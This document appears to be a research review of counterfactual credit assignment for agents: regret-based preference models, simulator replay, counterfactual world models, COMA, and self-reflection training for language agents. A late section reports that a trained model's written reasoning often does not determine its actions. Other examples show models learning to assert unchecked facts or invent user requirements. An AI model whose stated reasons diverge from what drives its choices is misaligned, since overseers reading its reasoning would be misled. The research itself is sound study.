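When people compare two clips, their foil may be the best thing the agent could have done. Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores what comes afterwards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions. When actions have predictable results,

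regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose the robot loses a point for every minute. In one clip it spends a minute in the side corridor, and in another, a minute on the rubble. Both clips have a reward of −1, so the older formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either.

At the start, the best possible total is −2, from taking the detour. After a minute in the corridor, the robot has one minute left, and its regret is −2 − (−1 − 1) = 0. After a minute on the rubble, it could still turn round and take the two-minute detour, so its regret is −2 − (−1 − 2) = 1. Applied to these regrets, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of about 73% that the partner will prefer the corridor clip.

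Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a van delivering goods on a grid. Regret predicted the choices modestly better than rewards alone, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. With small sets of preferences, however, agents trained using regret reached nearly optimal behaviour more often, while with large sets both methods always reached it.

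The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, but a partner who doesn't know about the side corridor may see nothing wrong with spending a minute on the rubble. The two models also imply different feedback for a robot that has stopped waiting and now clears the rubble straight away. The regret model still counts this as a mistake because the detour is better, while the other model treats it as an improvement on the robot's old habit.

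### Remembering a better agent

The foil can also be something the trainer happened to see earlier. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 people to rate agents playing Atari games. Each person watched a weak, moderate or expert agent and then a moderate one. In all three games, people who had first seen an expert rated the moderate agent lower than the control group did, and people who had first seen a weak agent rated it higher.

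In a further test on Pong, the researchers found no significant effect when the second player had completed 80% of its training, perhaps because it already looked too much like the expert. When they displayed the game score, seeing a weak player still raised the next rating, but the effect of seeing an expert was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.069).

In separate simulations without human trainers, Ramesh and colleagues multiplied the games' rewards by a number that shrank as the agent set new records. In Breakout, exponential shrinking cut the final score from 24.2 to 0.4 or less. But when the rewards shrank linearly and only once, halfway through training, agents scored higher than the baseline in all four games. The researchers chose these patterns rather than fitting them to the human ratings. The Breakout result therefore shows how badly a learning algorithm can react to shrinking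 rewards, but it doesn't measure how much harm human contrast effects do.

### Recording the foil

A score based on an agent's habits can become misleading when those habits change. Suppose the partner gives +1 for clearing because the robot used to wait. If the robot trains on that score again after learning to go round, it may go back to clearing. The comparison "clearing is better than waiting" remains true whatever the robot learns.

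Anyone who stores feedback for later training should therefore store the foil with it. This is easy if the trainer named an action. Otherwise, the record could include the policy version the trainer was watching and the behaviour that came just before, so the algorithm can account for both.

Trainers may also accept a standard that the designers choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers steered people towards either regret or the rewards within each clip. People steered towards the rewards gave significantly less weight to whether the agent ended up in a better position. Designers of the rescue robot could likewise ask its partner, "Was this better than what it did last time?" or "Was this the best it could have done?", and save the question with the answer.

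## How can an agent estimate what another action would have achieved?

When a partner tells the robot to go round, the partner supplies the estimate that the detour takes two minutes. A robot on its own knows only how its actual choice turned out, so it has to estimate what other actions would have achieved. It can return to the same moment and try something else, predict the result with a world model, or work out how the actual episode would have changed. A language model can also reflect on alternatives in words, but the first three methods all produce a score that the agent can use directly in training.

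### Going back and trying again

In a simulator, the robot can try both routes. The program saves the simulation's state just before the choice, lets the robot clear the rubble, then restores that state and sends the robot around the rubble instead. It also has to save the state of the random number generator, which determines chance events. Otherwise the ceiling might collapse in only one run, and the robot would attribute the difference to its route.

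Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, measured how much this matters in a simulation where eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire that spreads partly by chance. Moghaddasi replayed single steps with and without one agent's firefighting and compared how much burned. The variance of the result was 934 times larger when the two replays had different chance events than when they had the same ones. With different chance events, firefighting appeared to make the fire worse in nearly half of the comparisons, which is impossible under the simulator's rules.

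Teams of language models can do something similar without a simulator, because they communicate in text. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes rewinding a team's conversation to one message, replacing that message and letting the other models continue. The rerun is a fair test if the record includes everything that affects what follows, such as web search results, or if the program can resample the random parts. It isn't fair if an agent has already made a change outside the conversation that nobody can undo.

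A real robot can't put the rubble back, so it has to rely on a model.

### Predicting the average outcome

The robot can use its world model to predict the score for taking the side corridor without going there, and the prediction might be 9. But this is an average over all possible outcomes, and it doesn't account for what the robot has just learned about this particular building.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a boat in a hidden current. Before the boat sets off, the best possible prediction averages over all the currents it might meet. The boat's final position then reveals how far the current pushed it. But an ordinary world model still averages over all possible currents when predicting where another heading would have led.

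### Carrying the luck over

Counterfactual inference uses the actual outcome. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes it in three steps: infer the hidden circumstances behind what happened, change the action, and predict the result in the same circumstances.

Suppose the robot's model expected clearing the rubble to score 4, but it scored 3. The luck was 3 − 4 = −1. The model expects going round to score 9, so with the same luck it would have scored 8. In general,

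estimated score of the alternative = actual score + (expected score of the alternative − expected score of the actual action)

which here is 3 + (9 − 4) = 8. The robot's choice therefore cost it 5 points. If the robot had compared its actual 3 with the expected 9, it would have put the cost at 6, and blamed its decision for a point it lost to bad luck.

This calculation is right only if the luck would have affected both actions equally. Thick smoke throughout the building would have lowered the robot's score by a point on either route. But if an unusually heavy slab in the rubble caused the loss, the detour would still have scored 9. A worn motor would have lowered the score more on whichever route strained the motor more.

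More experience can't always show the robot how luck would have affected the action it didn't take. Suppose that luck adds or subtracts one point, with equal probability. In building A, luck that helps clearing also helps going round, while in building B it hurts going round. In both buildings, clearing scores 3 or 5 equally often, and going round scores 8 or 10 equally often, so the records of past rescues look the same. But after a clearing that scored 3, going round would have scored 8 in building A and 10 in building B. The robot never sees both outcomes of one rescue, so it can't tell which building it is in. *Counterfactual World Models* includes a general proof of this, and *WhatIf* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for robots that handle objects.

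In building B, the robot's estimate would be more accurate if it ignored its luck. Carrying the luck over gives an estimate of 8, which is off by two points, while the plain prediction of 9 is off by one.

Knowledge of physics can sometimes justify assuming that chance would have changed the other action's outcome by the same amount. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and a current, their combined effect over a short time is close to the sum of their separate effects. The error, as a share of the variance that the disturbance causes, is roughly proportional to the square of the duration.

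*Counterfactual World Models* reports tests on four simulated tasks, including moving a robot hand and carrying liquid. Predictions that assumed the same luck as in the actual attempt explained 86–96% of the variation in what would have happened, compared with 38–46% for the same world models without that assumption. In 35–69% of cases, the method also found an action that would have reached the goal. A planner with a perfect model of the simulator, but no information about the actual outcome, did so in 14–23% of cases.

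The method failed when a disturbance scaled the robot's commands, as a worn motor does, and when objects might or might not touch. The researchers also applied it to one short movement at a time, and ten minutes of shifting rubble would be much harder.

### Credit in a team

Agents that work together often share one score, which says little about what each of them contributed. If another robot finds the victim quickly, the team scores well even if our robot wasted its time. A difference reward addresses this by comparing the team's score with what it would have been if one agent had done something else:

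difference reward = team score − team score if this agent had taken a default action

The other agents' actions stay the same. The rescue robot's default action could be waiting, but many tasks have no obvious default. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduces COMA, a method that doesn't require choosing a default action. COMA compares the value of the agent's action with a baseline, which is the average value of all its possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose each one. With the numbers below, the baseline is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.9.

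| | Clear | Go round | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected team score | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Credit compared with waiting | +3 | +8 | 0 |
| Credit compared with the COMA baseline | −0.9 | +4.1 | −3.9 |

If the robot clears the rubble, a comparison with waiting reinforces that choice, while COMA discourages it.

Averaged over many rescues, however, both comparisons change the policy in the same way. Foerster and colleagues prove that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took. When the default is waiting, clearing earns +3 but going round earns +8. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the larger increase for going round eventually makes clearing less likely. The choice of baseline still matters because it affects how much the updates vary, and a robot that learns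 from only a few rescues may never get close to the average.

COMA gets its expected scores from a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's future reward for each action. Foerster and colleagues tested it in four battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft. Teams trained with COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of their battles, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% when an ordinary estimate of how good the situation was replaced the counterfactual baseline.

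### Looking back at a real episode

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents with a counterfactual world model. It takes a real episode and changes the actions while keeping the random factors the same, whereas an ordinary world model generates a new episode from scratch.

Their method usually works with groups of four episodes. One is real, and the other three are imagined versions that start from the same state, with new actions sampled from the agent's policy. The credit for each episode is its score minus the average of the other three. The agent then becomes more likely to take an episode's actions if its credit is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

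Suppose the robot cleared the rubble, with a luck of −1, and scored 3. In the imagined versions, which have the same luck, it clears the rubble again (scoring 3), goes round (8) and waits (0). The real episode's credit is 3 − (3 + 8 + 0)/3, or about −0.67. If the luck had been +5, all four scores would have been six points higher and the credit would have been the same. If each episode had its own luck, a lucky wait could have scored higher than an unlucky detour.

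The researchers built these models in two ways. With a simulator, they could train on pairs of outcomes that had the same chance events but different actions. Without such pairs, they used a diffusion world model, which turns random noise into the next image of a game. They worked backwards from the real next image to the noise that would have produced it, then used that noise and a different action to generate a new image.

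In one experiment, the agent saw a number from −10 to 10 and had to choose the same number, but random noise shifted its choice before it got its reward. The table compares methods that use separate noise for each episode with methods that reuse the same noise. The variance columns use exact outcomes from a simulator. The bias columns use learned models and give the average error in the update as a percentage of the correct update's size.

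| Noise (standard deviation) | Variance, separate luck | Variance, same luck | Bias, ordinary world model | Bias, counterfactual world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71 | 71 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 18,794 | 1,551 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 268,276 | 5,989 | 179% | 0.3% |

With almost no noise, the methods perform alike because there is almost no luck to hold fixed. At the highest noise level, holding luck fixed reduced the variance by a factor of about 45. After ten million tries at that level, agents trained with exact counterfactuals had an expected reward of −25, compared with −57 for agents trained on separate simulations and 0 for a perfect agent.

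The counterfactual models were also more accurate when there was a lot of noise. An ordinary model has to learn how the noise is distributed, but a counterfactual model can infer the noise from the real outcome and only has to learn what the action changes.

Kim and colleagues also tested the diffusion version on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under random obstacles. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for those trained with an ordinary world model. But the ordinary model's results varied widely across its fifteen runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. PPO, a standard algorithm that doesn't use counterfactuals, did slightly better than either, at 3.3%. Training with the counterfactual model also took about ten times as long as training in the game itself. The method therefore makes most sense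 where real attempts are difficult to make, as in a rescue.

The agent doesn't need to know what would have happened in each episode. Kim and colleagues prove that the average update is correct if the model gets the distribution of outcomes right for each action, even if it pairs one action's outcomes with another's wrongly. Going round averages 9 in both building A and building B, so a robot that learns over many rescues will reach the same conclusion in either. The pairing does matter to someone who wants to know how much worse one decision made the outcome.

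Holding luck fixed can also slow learning. In a test where luck mainly determined which of two actions was better, doing so made the variance up to 3.45 times larger. The agents ended up choosing the better action with 83.5% probability, compared with 85.5% when each episode had its own luck. The theory also assumes that luck is independent from one step to the next, which rules out lasting hidden conditions, such as a damaged wheel.

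### When the model is wrong

Suppose the ceiling of the side corridor has fallen in, so the detour would have scored 1. The robot's model doesn't include the collapse and estimates that the detour would have scored 8. The robot concludes that clearing the rubble lost it five points, when it gained two, and trains itself to take the detour next time. It may discover the error only when it reaches the blocked corridor.

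If the model overestimates every action by two points, the differences between actions are still correct. Errors that differ between actions are harmful, and they are likely because the robot has less experience with actions it rarely takes.

A model can also predict scores well and still train an agent to prefer the worse action. If two actions would lead to team scores of 100 and 101, predictions of 102 and 99 are each within 2% but reverse the order. Moghaddasi found a similar problem with COMA-style critics in the wildfire simulation. Four critics explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's results, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. More replays, at earlier moments in the fires, raised this estimate to between 20 and 42 times. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

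This credit didn't help in training. Moghaddasi scored each team by how long the average part of the map burned, so lower scores were better. Teams whose agents all received the same reward scored 26.6%, and those with a COMA-style critic scored 27.0%. Difference rewards from replays lowered the score to 20.9%. In half of the runs with a critic, the policy had stopped changing, but attempts to fix this didn't make the critic more useful.

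Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a team of two language models, where one plans a solution to a maths problem and the other carries it out. They reran each alternative plan 16 times to produce a reference ranking. Rankings from four reruns correlated at 0.69 with this reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Replay is therefore the better choice where possible.

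Kim and colleagues' imagined dinosaur games also contained errors, with a missing or invented obstacle in about 10% of the frames. Doubling the number of steps used to generate each frame reduced this to 4% but nearly doubled the running time. The errors did little harm in this game because the bias they caused was small compared with the ordinary noise in the updates.

### Why a human partner is hard to hold fixed

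Difference rewards and COMA keep the teammates' actions the same, which makes sense if everyone acts at once, but less so if teammates can react to each other. If the robot had gone round the rubble, a partner who was helping to clear it would probably have followed the robot or called for help, rather than carrying on as if it were still there. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) likewise assumes that other road users would have moved exactly as they did, but if a car had braked sooner, the driver behind would probably have braked too.

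If the partner can react, it is harder to tell who deserves credit for the outcome. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that suggests sepsis treatments to a clinician, who can override it. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient did badly. Treatment E might seem to have been a better suggestion only because the clinician would have overridden it with something else. To separate these effects, the researchers estimate what would have happened if the AI had acted as it did but the clinician had responded as if it had suggested E. They tested this method in simulations. It requires assumptions about how chance affects each person's or program's choices.

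Moghaddasi could let teammates react because they were programs with fixed policies, which the simulator could rerun from the same moment. Nobody can reset a person this way, because a partner who repeats the rescue remembers the first attempt and may be more tired or trust the robot less. Kim and colleagues tested their method with up to 60 agents in one task, but the agents all chose at the same time, so none could respond to another's choice.

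A robot could learn from past rescues how people usually react, and use this to predict what its partner would have done. But its partner might have reacted differently that day. The robot could also ask its partner, "What would you have done if I had gone round?", though the answer would be a guess too.

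## Can language-model agents learn by reflecting on alternative actions?

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text, such as "click on the blue shirt". It can also write about what it should have done instead, so the same model can act and provide its own feedback. However, a model that chose a bad action may also give a poor explanation of what it should have done.

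### Reflections kept in the prompt

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, a well-known method of this kind. After failing a task, the agent reviews what it did and what happened, writes itself advice, and tries again with that advice in its prompt. The model itself doesn't change. A rescue robot that lost ten minutes to the rubble might write "look for a side corridor first" and read this before its second attempt.

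*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a model with seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model succeeded at 31% of simulated household tasks when it only reasoned before each action, and at 43% with Reflexion. On simulated shopping, Reflexion raised the success rate from 20% to 29%, but on two puzzle games the gain was less than half a percentage point. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which unlike Reflexion changes the model, reached 77% on the household tasks and 67% on shopping.

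Reflexion also requires the agent to repeat the same task, and what the agent learns doesn't carry over to a different one. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, point out that many tasks can't be repeated. For example, a cook who ruins a dish may have used up the ingredients. They trained a separate model, the reflector, to read a batch of attempts and write instructions for tasks the agent hasn't seen. During training, they scored these instructions by having the agent use them to retry the tasks in the original batch, so the reflector learned to identify what the agent should have done differently. On most kinds of task held back from training, trained reflectors wrote more useful instructions than an untrained one.

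### Learning from alternatives to an expert's actions

Other methods use reflection to change the model. Most start from imitation learning, which trains an agent to reproduce an expert's actions. An imitating agent never finds out what would have happened if it had done something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill this gap with a self-reflection method that has four steps:

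1. At each state in an expert's demonstration, the agent proposes a few alternative actions.
2. A program executes the expert's action and each alternative, and records what happens next.
3. The same model reads the situation, the actions and their outcomes, and explains why the expert's action is the best choice.
4. Training teaches the model to write this explanation and then the expert's action, given only the situation.

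Suppose a customer wants a shirt for under $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the agent proposes a red one for $30. In Zhang and colleagues' example explanation, the red shirt matches the colour preference but exceeds the budget, while the blue one meets both the style requirement and the budget. They hope the agent will learn to check such constraints when it shops for other things too.

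The loss for each example is

loss = −log p(reason, expert action | situation)

which is the same as

−log p(reason | situation) − log p(expert action | situation, reason)

The second term is small when the reason makes the expert's action easy to predict. If the model gives the blue shirt a probability of 0.5 without a reason and 0.9 after writing about the budget, this term falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The method needs no reward, which is useful on websites that don't show whether the agent filled in a form correctly. The researchers also keep the plain expert examples in the training data.

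In the fourth step, the model has to write the explanation without seeing the outcomes of the alternatives. This is harmless in the shirt example if both prices are on the page. In another of the researchers' examples, an agent has to move a log file into a new folder called "archive". One alternative, listing the directory, reveals that the folder already exists, so creating it is dismissed in the explanation as redundant. Training on this explanation could teach the model to assert that a folder exists without checking.

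Zhang and colleagues tested self-reflection in eight environments with three models. They also tested implicit world modelling, which uses alternative actions but no explanations. The agent first learns to predict what each action leads to, then learns to copy the expert. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

| Environment | Imitation | Predicting outcomes | Self-reflection |
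|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing several searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
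| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Self-reflection beat imitation by 0.6 to 15 points in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The researchers give no error bars, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for gains in every combination. Self-reflection also raised the ALFWorld agent's score from 63.3 to 72.7 in an unfamiliar setting.

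It's less clear that the agents needed the explanations. Self-reflection scored higher than predicting outcomes in 13 of the 24 combinations and lower in nine, with two ties. Its biggest and most consistent advantage was in planning trips, where a plan has to satisfy several constraints. In an online shop whose pages respond predictably, learning what each click does seems about as useful as learning why one click is better than another.

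Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives per state. Larger sets were more likely to include another action that would also have succeeded, which leaves the model with no real difference to explain. The researchers also think current models struggle to compare many actions and outcomes at once. Predicting outcomes has neither problem, and its results kept improving as the number of alternatives grew.

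### Is it the contrast that helps?

Zhang and colleagues also compared self-reflection with training methods that don't use the outcomes of the alternatives. In one, which follows STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), the model writes a reason for the expert's action without considering alternatives, then trains on the reason and the action together. Another uses DPO to make the expert's action more likely relative to the agent's alternatives, without any reasons. The results are again for Llama-3.1-8B.

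| Training | Alternatives | Outcomes | Reasons | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | no | no | no | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| One-sided reasons | no | no | yes | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| DPO | yes | no | no | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Predicting outcomes | yes | yes | no | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | yes | yes | yes | 58.2 | 85.2 |

Agents trained on one-sided reasons did worse than agents trained without reasons. On WebShop, they scored 33 points lower than agents trained on contrastive reasons. At first sight, this is strong evidence for contrastive explanations, and it is one of the few direct comparisons in which the learner is an agent rather than a person.

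The two kinds of reason differ in more than the contrast. The model could see what each action had led to when it wrote the contrastive reasons, but not when it wrote the one-sided ones, and the researchers suspect that some of the one-sided reasons contained invented facts. An agent that trains on invented facts may do badly whether or not its reasons mention an alternative.

The other rows suggest that the evidence matters a lot. Agents that only predicted outcomes did as well as those that also learned from explanations. DPO, which compares actions without reasons or outcomes, gave about half the gain of self-reflection. That figure overstates how well DPO worked, because its training collapsed within tens of steps and the researchers report the best version from before the collapse.

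Two more groups would separate the causes. One would train on one-sided reasons that the model wrote after seeing the outcome of the expert's action, and the other would train on comparisons that the model wrote without trying any actions.

### Rewarding the choice instead of the reason

Self-reflection trains a model to reproduce a fixed explanation word for word. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches the model to repeat a judgement rather than make one. In the paper's method, ACT, the model sees the situation and two possible actions, one from the expert and one proposed by the untrained model. A program shuffles the actions so that their order doesn't reveal which is the expert's. The model reasons in writing about which is better and then names its choice.

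It earns a reward of 1 for naming the expert's action and, in some environments, 0.1 for a different but valid one. Nobody checks the reasoning. The model answers each question eight times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

credit = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model must choose between going round the rubble, as the expert did, and clearing it. If it picks the detour in six of its eight answers and clearing in the other two, the average reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. Each correct answer gets a credit of about 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes the whole text of a correct answer, including its reasoning, more likely and the whole text of a wrong one less likely. If all eight answers agree, the credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

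ACT teaches the model to judge actions, so the researchers follow it with ordinary imitation learning, which teaches the model to produce them. The finished agent doesn't need a pair of actions to choose from. The table compares this combined training with imitation learning alone and with the researchers' own version of Early Experience. They tested the ALFWorld agents in familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

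| Model and training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Early Experience | 86.4 | 79.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ACT then imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, imitation | 62.6 | 57.0 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Early Experience | 42.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ACT then imitation | 74.5 | 67.4 | 14.8 | 10.4 |

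ACT adds a training stage, which might help regardless of what the model learns in it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another Qwen agent by imitation alone, with as many passes through the data as ACT. It scored 84.8 in familiar rooms, 79.1 in unfamiliar ones and 22.0 on ScienceWorld, so extra imitation doesn't explain ACT's gains there. On WebShop it scored 31.4, which reduced ACT's lead to 0.6 points.

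Other controls used the same pairs of actions but changed what the model did with them. All of these Qwen agents then went through imitation learning and finally reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves.

| Extra stage at the start | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Copy the expert's action | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
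| DPO on the pair | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| Choose from the pair without reasoning | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
| Choose from the pair after reasoning (ACT) | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

On ScienceWorld, DPO produced about three-quarters of ACT's gain without written reasons, so much of the benefit there could come from the comparison itself. But agents that chose from the same pairs without reasoning did worse than agents with no extra stage. Written reasoning therefore seems to matter when the model learns by choosing, at least on WebShop and ScienceWorld. In unfamiliar rooms, copying the expert worked best.

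Differences of a point or two may not mean much. The researchers tested each model three times, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone trained the models again.

### Why Early Experience failed with Olmo

The drop from 62.6 to 42.6 with Olmo is the most worrying result for self-reflection, which never scored below imitation in the original experiments. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it roughly matched imitation with Qwen3-8B. With a smaller Qwen model, it scored 88.6 in familiar rooms, compared with 85.0 for imitation.

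One possible explanation is that Olmo wrote poor reasons. Before training, it completed at most 12% of the household tasks, while Qwen3-8B completed up to 50%. A model that can't do a task may not understand why the expert's actions work, and self-reflection would then train it on its misunderstandings. But the smallest Llama model in the original experiments started at 8.6% and still gained 7.8 points over imitation.

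Olmo may also be particularly bad at learning from this kind of text. SAND, which also trains a model to copy written deliberation about alternatives, lowered Olmo's score to 36.9. But Agent-R, which trains on attempts that contain a mistake, a reflection and a correction, raised it to 66.4, so copying reflections isn't always harmful, even with Olmo.

Liu and colleagues also used about half as many ALFWorld training examples as the original experiments, and took them from a different expert. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. The result shows that self-reflection can do serious harm with an unsuitable model or set-up, but it doesn't refute the original experiments.

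### Comparing whole attempts

An agent without an expert to learn from can compare its own successes and failures. In RetroAgent, a method by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the agent estimates after each attempt how much of the task it completed and writes a lesson that it can read before similar tasks. Unlike Reflexion, RetroAgent also trains the model with reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested whether comparing attempts improves the lessons. Some agents wrote each lesson from a single attempt, while others compared the attempt with an earlier one that had the opposite result. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found invented claims in 8.8% of the single-attempt lessons about failures and in 3.8% of the comparative ones. For lessons about successes, the figures were 15.1% and 11.9%.

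On WebShop, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a success rate of 66.9%. Single-attempt lessons raised this to 70.3% and comparative lessons to 72.9%. The 2.6-point difference between the two kinds of lessons is small, since results varied by about two points between runs.

The order reversed when the researchers also trained the model to reflect, by rewarding it for correctly judging whether an attempt had succeeded. Agents that reflected on one attempt at a time reached 82.3%, compared with 77.1% for those that compared attempts, even though comparison made the judgements more accurate. The researchers suggest that a model shown two attempts can infer the result from their differences, so it never learns to evaluate a single attempt, which is all an agent has in the middle of a task.

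Comparing a whole successful attempt with a whole failed one is imprecise, because the two can differ in dozens of actions. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) look for the point where attempts at the same task diverge. They had found that Qwen3-8B made errors in 84% of its attempts at tasks with software tools, and later fixed only 19% of the erroneous steps.

Where attempts split and their results differ a lot, a stronger model compares the worst attempt with a better one and writes a hint. A program restores a saved state from after the split, adds the hint, and lets the agent try to recover. If the recovery earns more reward than the original attempt, training makes the actions in the recovery more likely. The prompt for this update leaves out the hint, so the agent learns to recover without one.

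These recovery attempts raised the overall score on two sets of tool-use tasks from 43.2 to 45.3. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts or the stronger model's knowledge rather than the comparison. Another version of the method, which serves as a partial control, draws its hints from moments when an agent gets stuck in a loop within a single attempt. The stronger model therefore has no better attempt to compare it with. This version scored 44.3, so the comparison might explain about one point of the gain.

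### Learning from a person's choices

The expert can also be an ordinary person whose behaviour the agent is supposed to predict. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to simulate customers for testing recommender systems, which suggest films or products. At each step in a recorded session, the model proposes actions that the customer didn't take. It then explains why the real choice was better and suited this customer's personality and preferences.

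The researchers varied the number of alternatives and measured how often the agent predicted a shopper's next action exactly.

| Alternatives per choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3% |
| 1 | 44.5% |
| 2 | 49.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% |
| 5 | 52.1% |

Comparison may be less useful than the first row suggests. In the researchers' formula, the human choices appear only in the part of the loss that trains on explanations. With no alternatives, that part disappears, so the agent learns how the shop works but not what people chose. An agent trained only to copy the human choices would have been a better baseline.

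The rise from 44.5% to 51.5% doesn't have this problem, since all those agents trained on human choices. But each alternative adds an explanation followed by the same human action, so an agent with three alternatives may also get more practice at predicting each choice.

### Do the written reasons drive the choice?

An agent's stated reason is faithful if it reflects what led to the choice. The reasons in both Early Experience and AlignUSER may not be faithful, because the model already knows the right answer when it writes them. This is similar to asking people to justify a choice after telling them what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people often fluently justify choices they never made, and many of Wu's participants later did the same. During the agent's training, the reason comes before the action, so it may come to influence later choices,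 but the model could also learn to produce the right action and a plausible reason separately.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ACT by interfering with the model's reasoning on 400 pairs of household actions it hadn't trained on. In some tests they made the model choose without reasoning, and in others they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as if the model had written it.

| Reasoning | Correct before training | Correct after ACT |
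|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| None | 46.3% | 80.8% |
| Inserted argument for the wrong action | 2.3% | 50.8% |

After training, the model's accuracy fell by 36 points when the researchers inserted a wrong argument, so the written reasoning does affect what the model does. But the model was still right 81% of the time without any reasoning, so in most cases it could reach the right answer without writing anything down.

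The researchers treat resistance to wrong arguments as a strength, which it is for an agent that has to act well. The model followed the inserted argument 82% of the time before training and 28% afterwards. But the same resistance is a problem for someone who reads the reasoning to find out why an agent acted. When the text before its answer supported the wrong action, the trained model still chose correctly half the time. After training, the model's reasoning was a better guide to the right action, but its actions depended less on that reasoning.

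The test also doesn't establish whether the reasons the model gives are the ones that determined its choice. An agent might click on the blue shirt because experts usually pick the first search result, but cite the budget as its reason. Researchers could check this by changing the shirt's price and seeing whether the choice changes along with the reason. The tested model had also completed only ACT training, so the finished agent might behave differently after imitation and further reinforcement learning.

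Bougie and colleagues measured whether the agent's reasons matched those that real shoppers gave. GPT-4o judged them coherent with the shoppers' reasons in 87% of steps, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. An agent can give a human-sounding reason that didn't cause its choice, so this is evidence of good imitation rather than of faithfulness.

### When the expert isn't right

Early Experience and ACT both assume that the expert's action is better than the alternative, but often the two are equally good. In one household task, an agent has to put two books on a bed and finds three books on a desk. The expert takes book 3. If the agent proposed taking book 1 instead, ACT would count that as a mistake, although either book would do. The model can't learn anything useful from such a pair of actions, and might learn the expert's arbitrary habits.

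Self-reflection goes further because the model has to invent a reason. In one WebShop example, a customer wants blue wireless headphones for under $130. The expert chooses a blue pair without decorative ears, and one alternative is a blue pair with ears. The customer said nothing about ears, but the model's explanation rejects them because they "may not be the desired style". Training on this explanation teaches the agent to add requirements the customer never mentioned.

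The expert can also be wrong. Suppose the alternative is better in one pair out of ten. A perfect judge of actions would then earn the full reward in only 90% of ACT's pairs, while a perfect copy of the expert would earn it in all of them, so training would favour the copy. Liu and colleagues argue that most of the alternatives are worse because they come from a model with no training on the task. This argument becomes weaker as models improve, since a model as good as the expert will often propose a better action.

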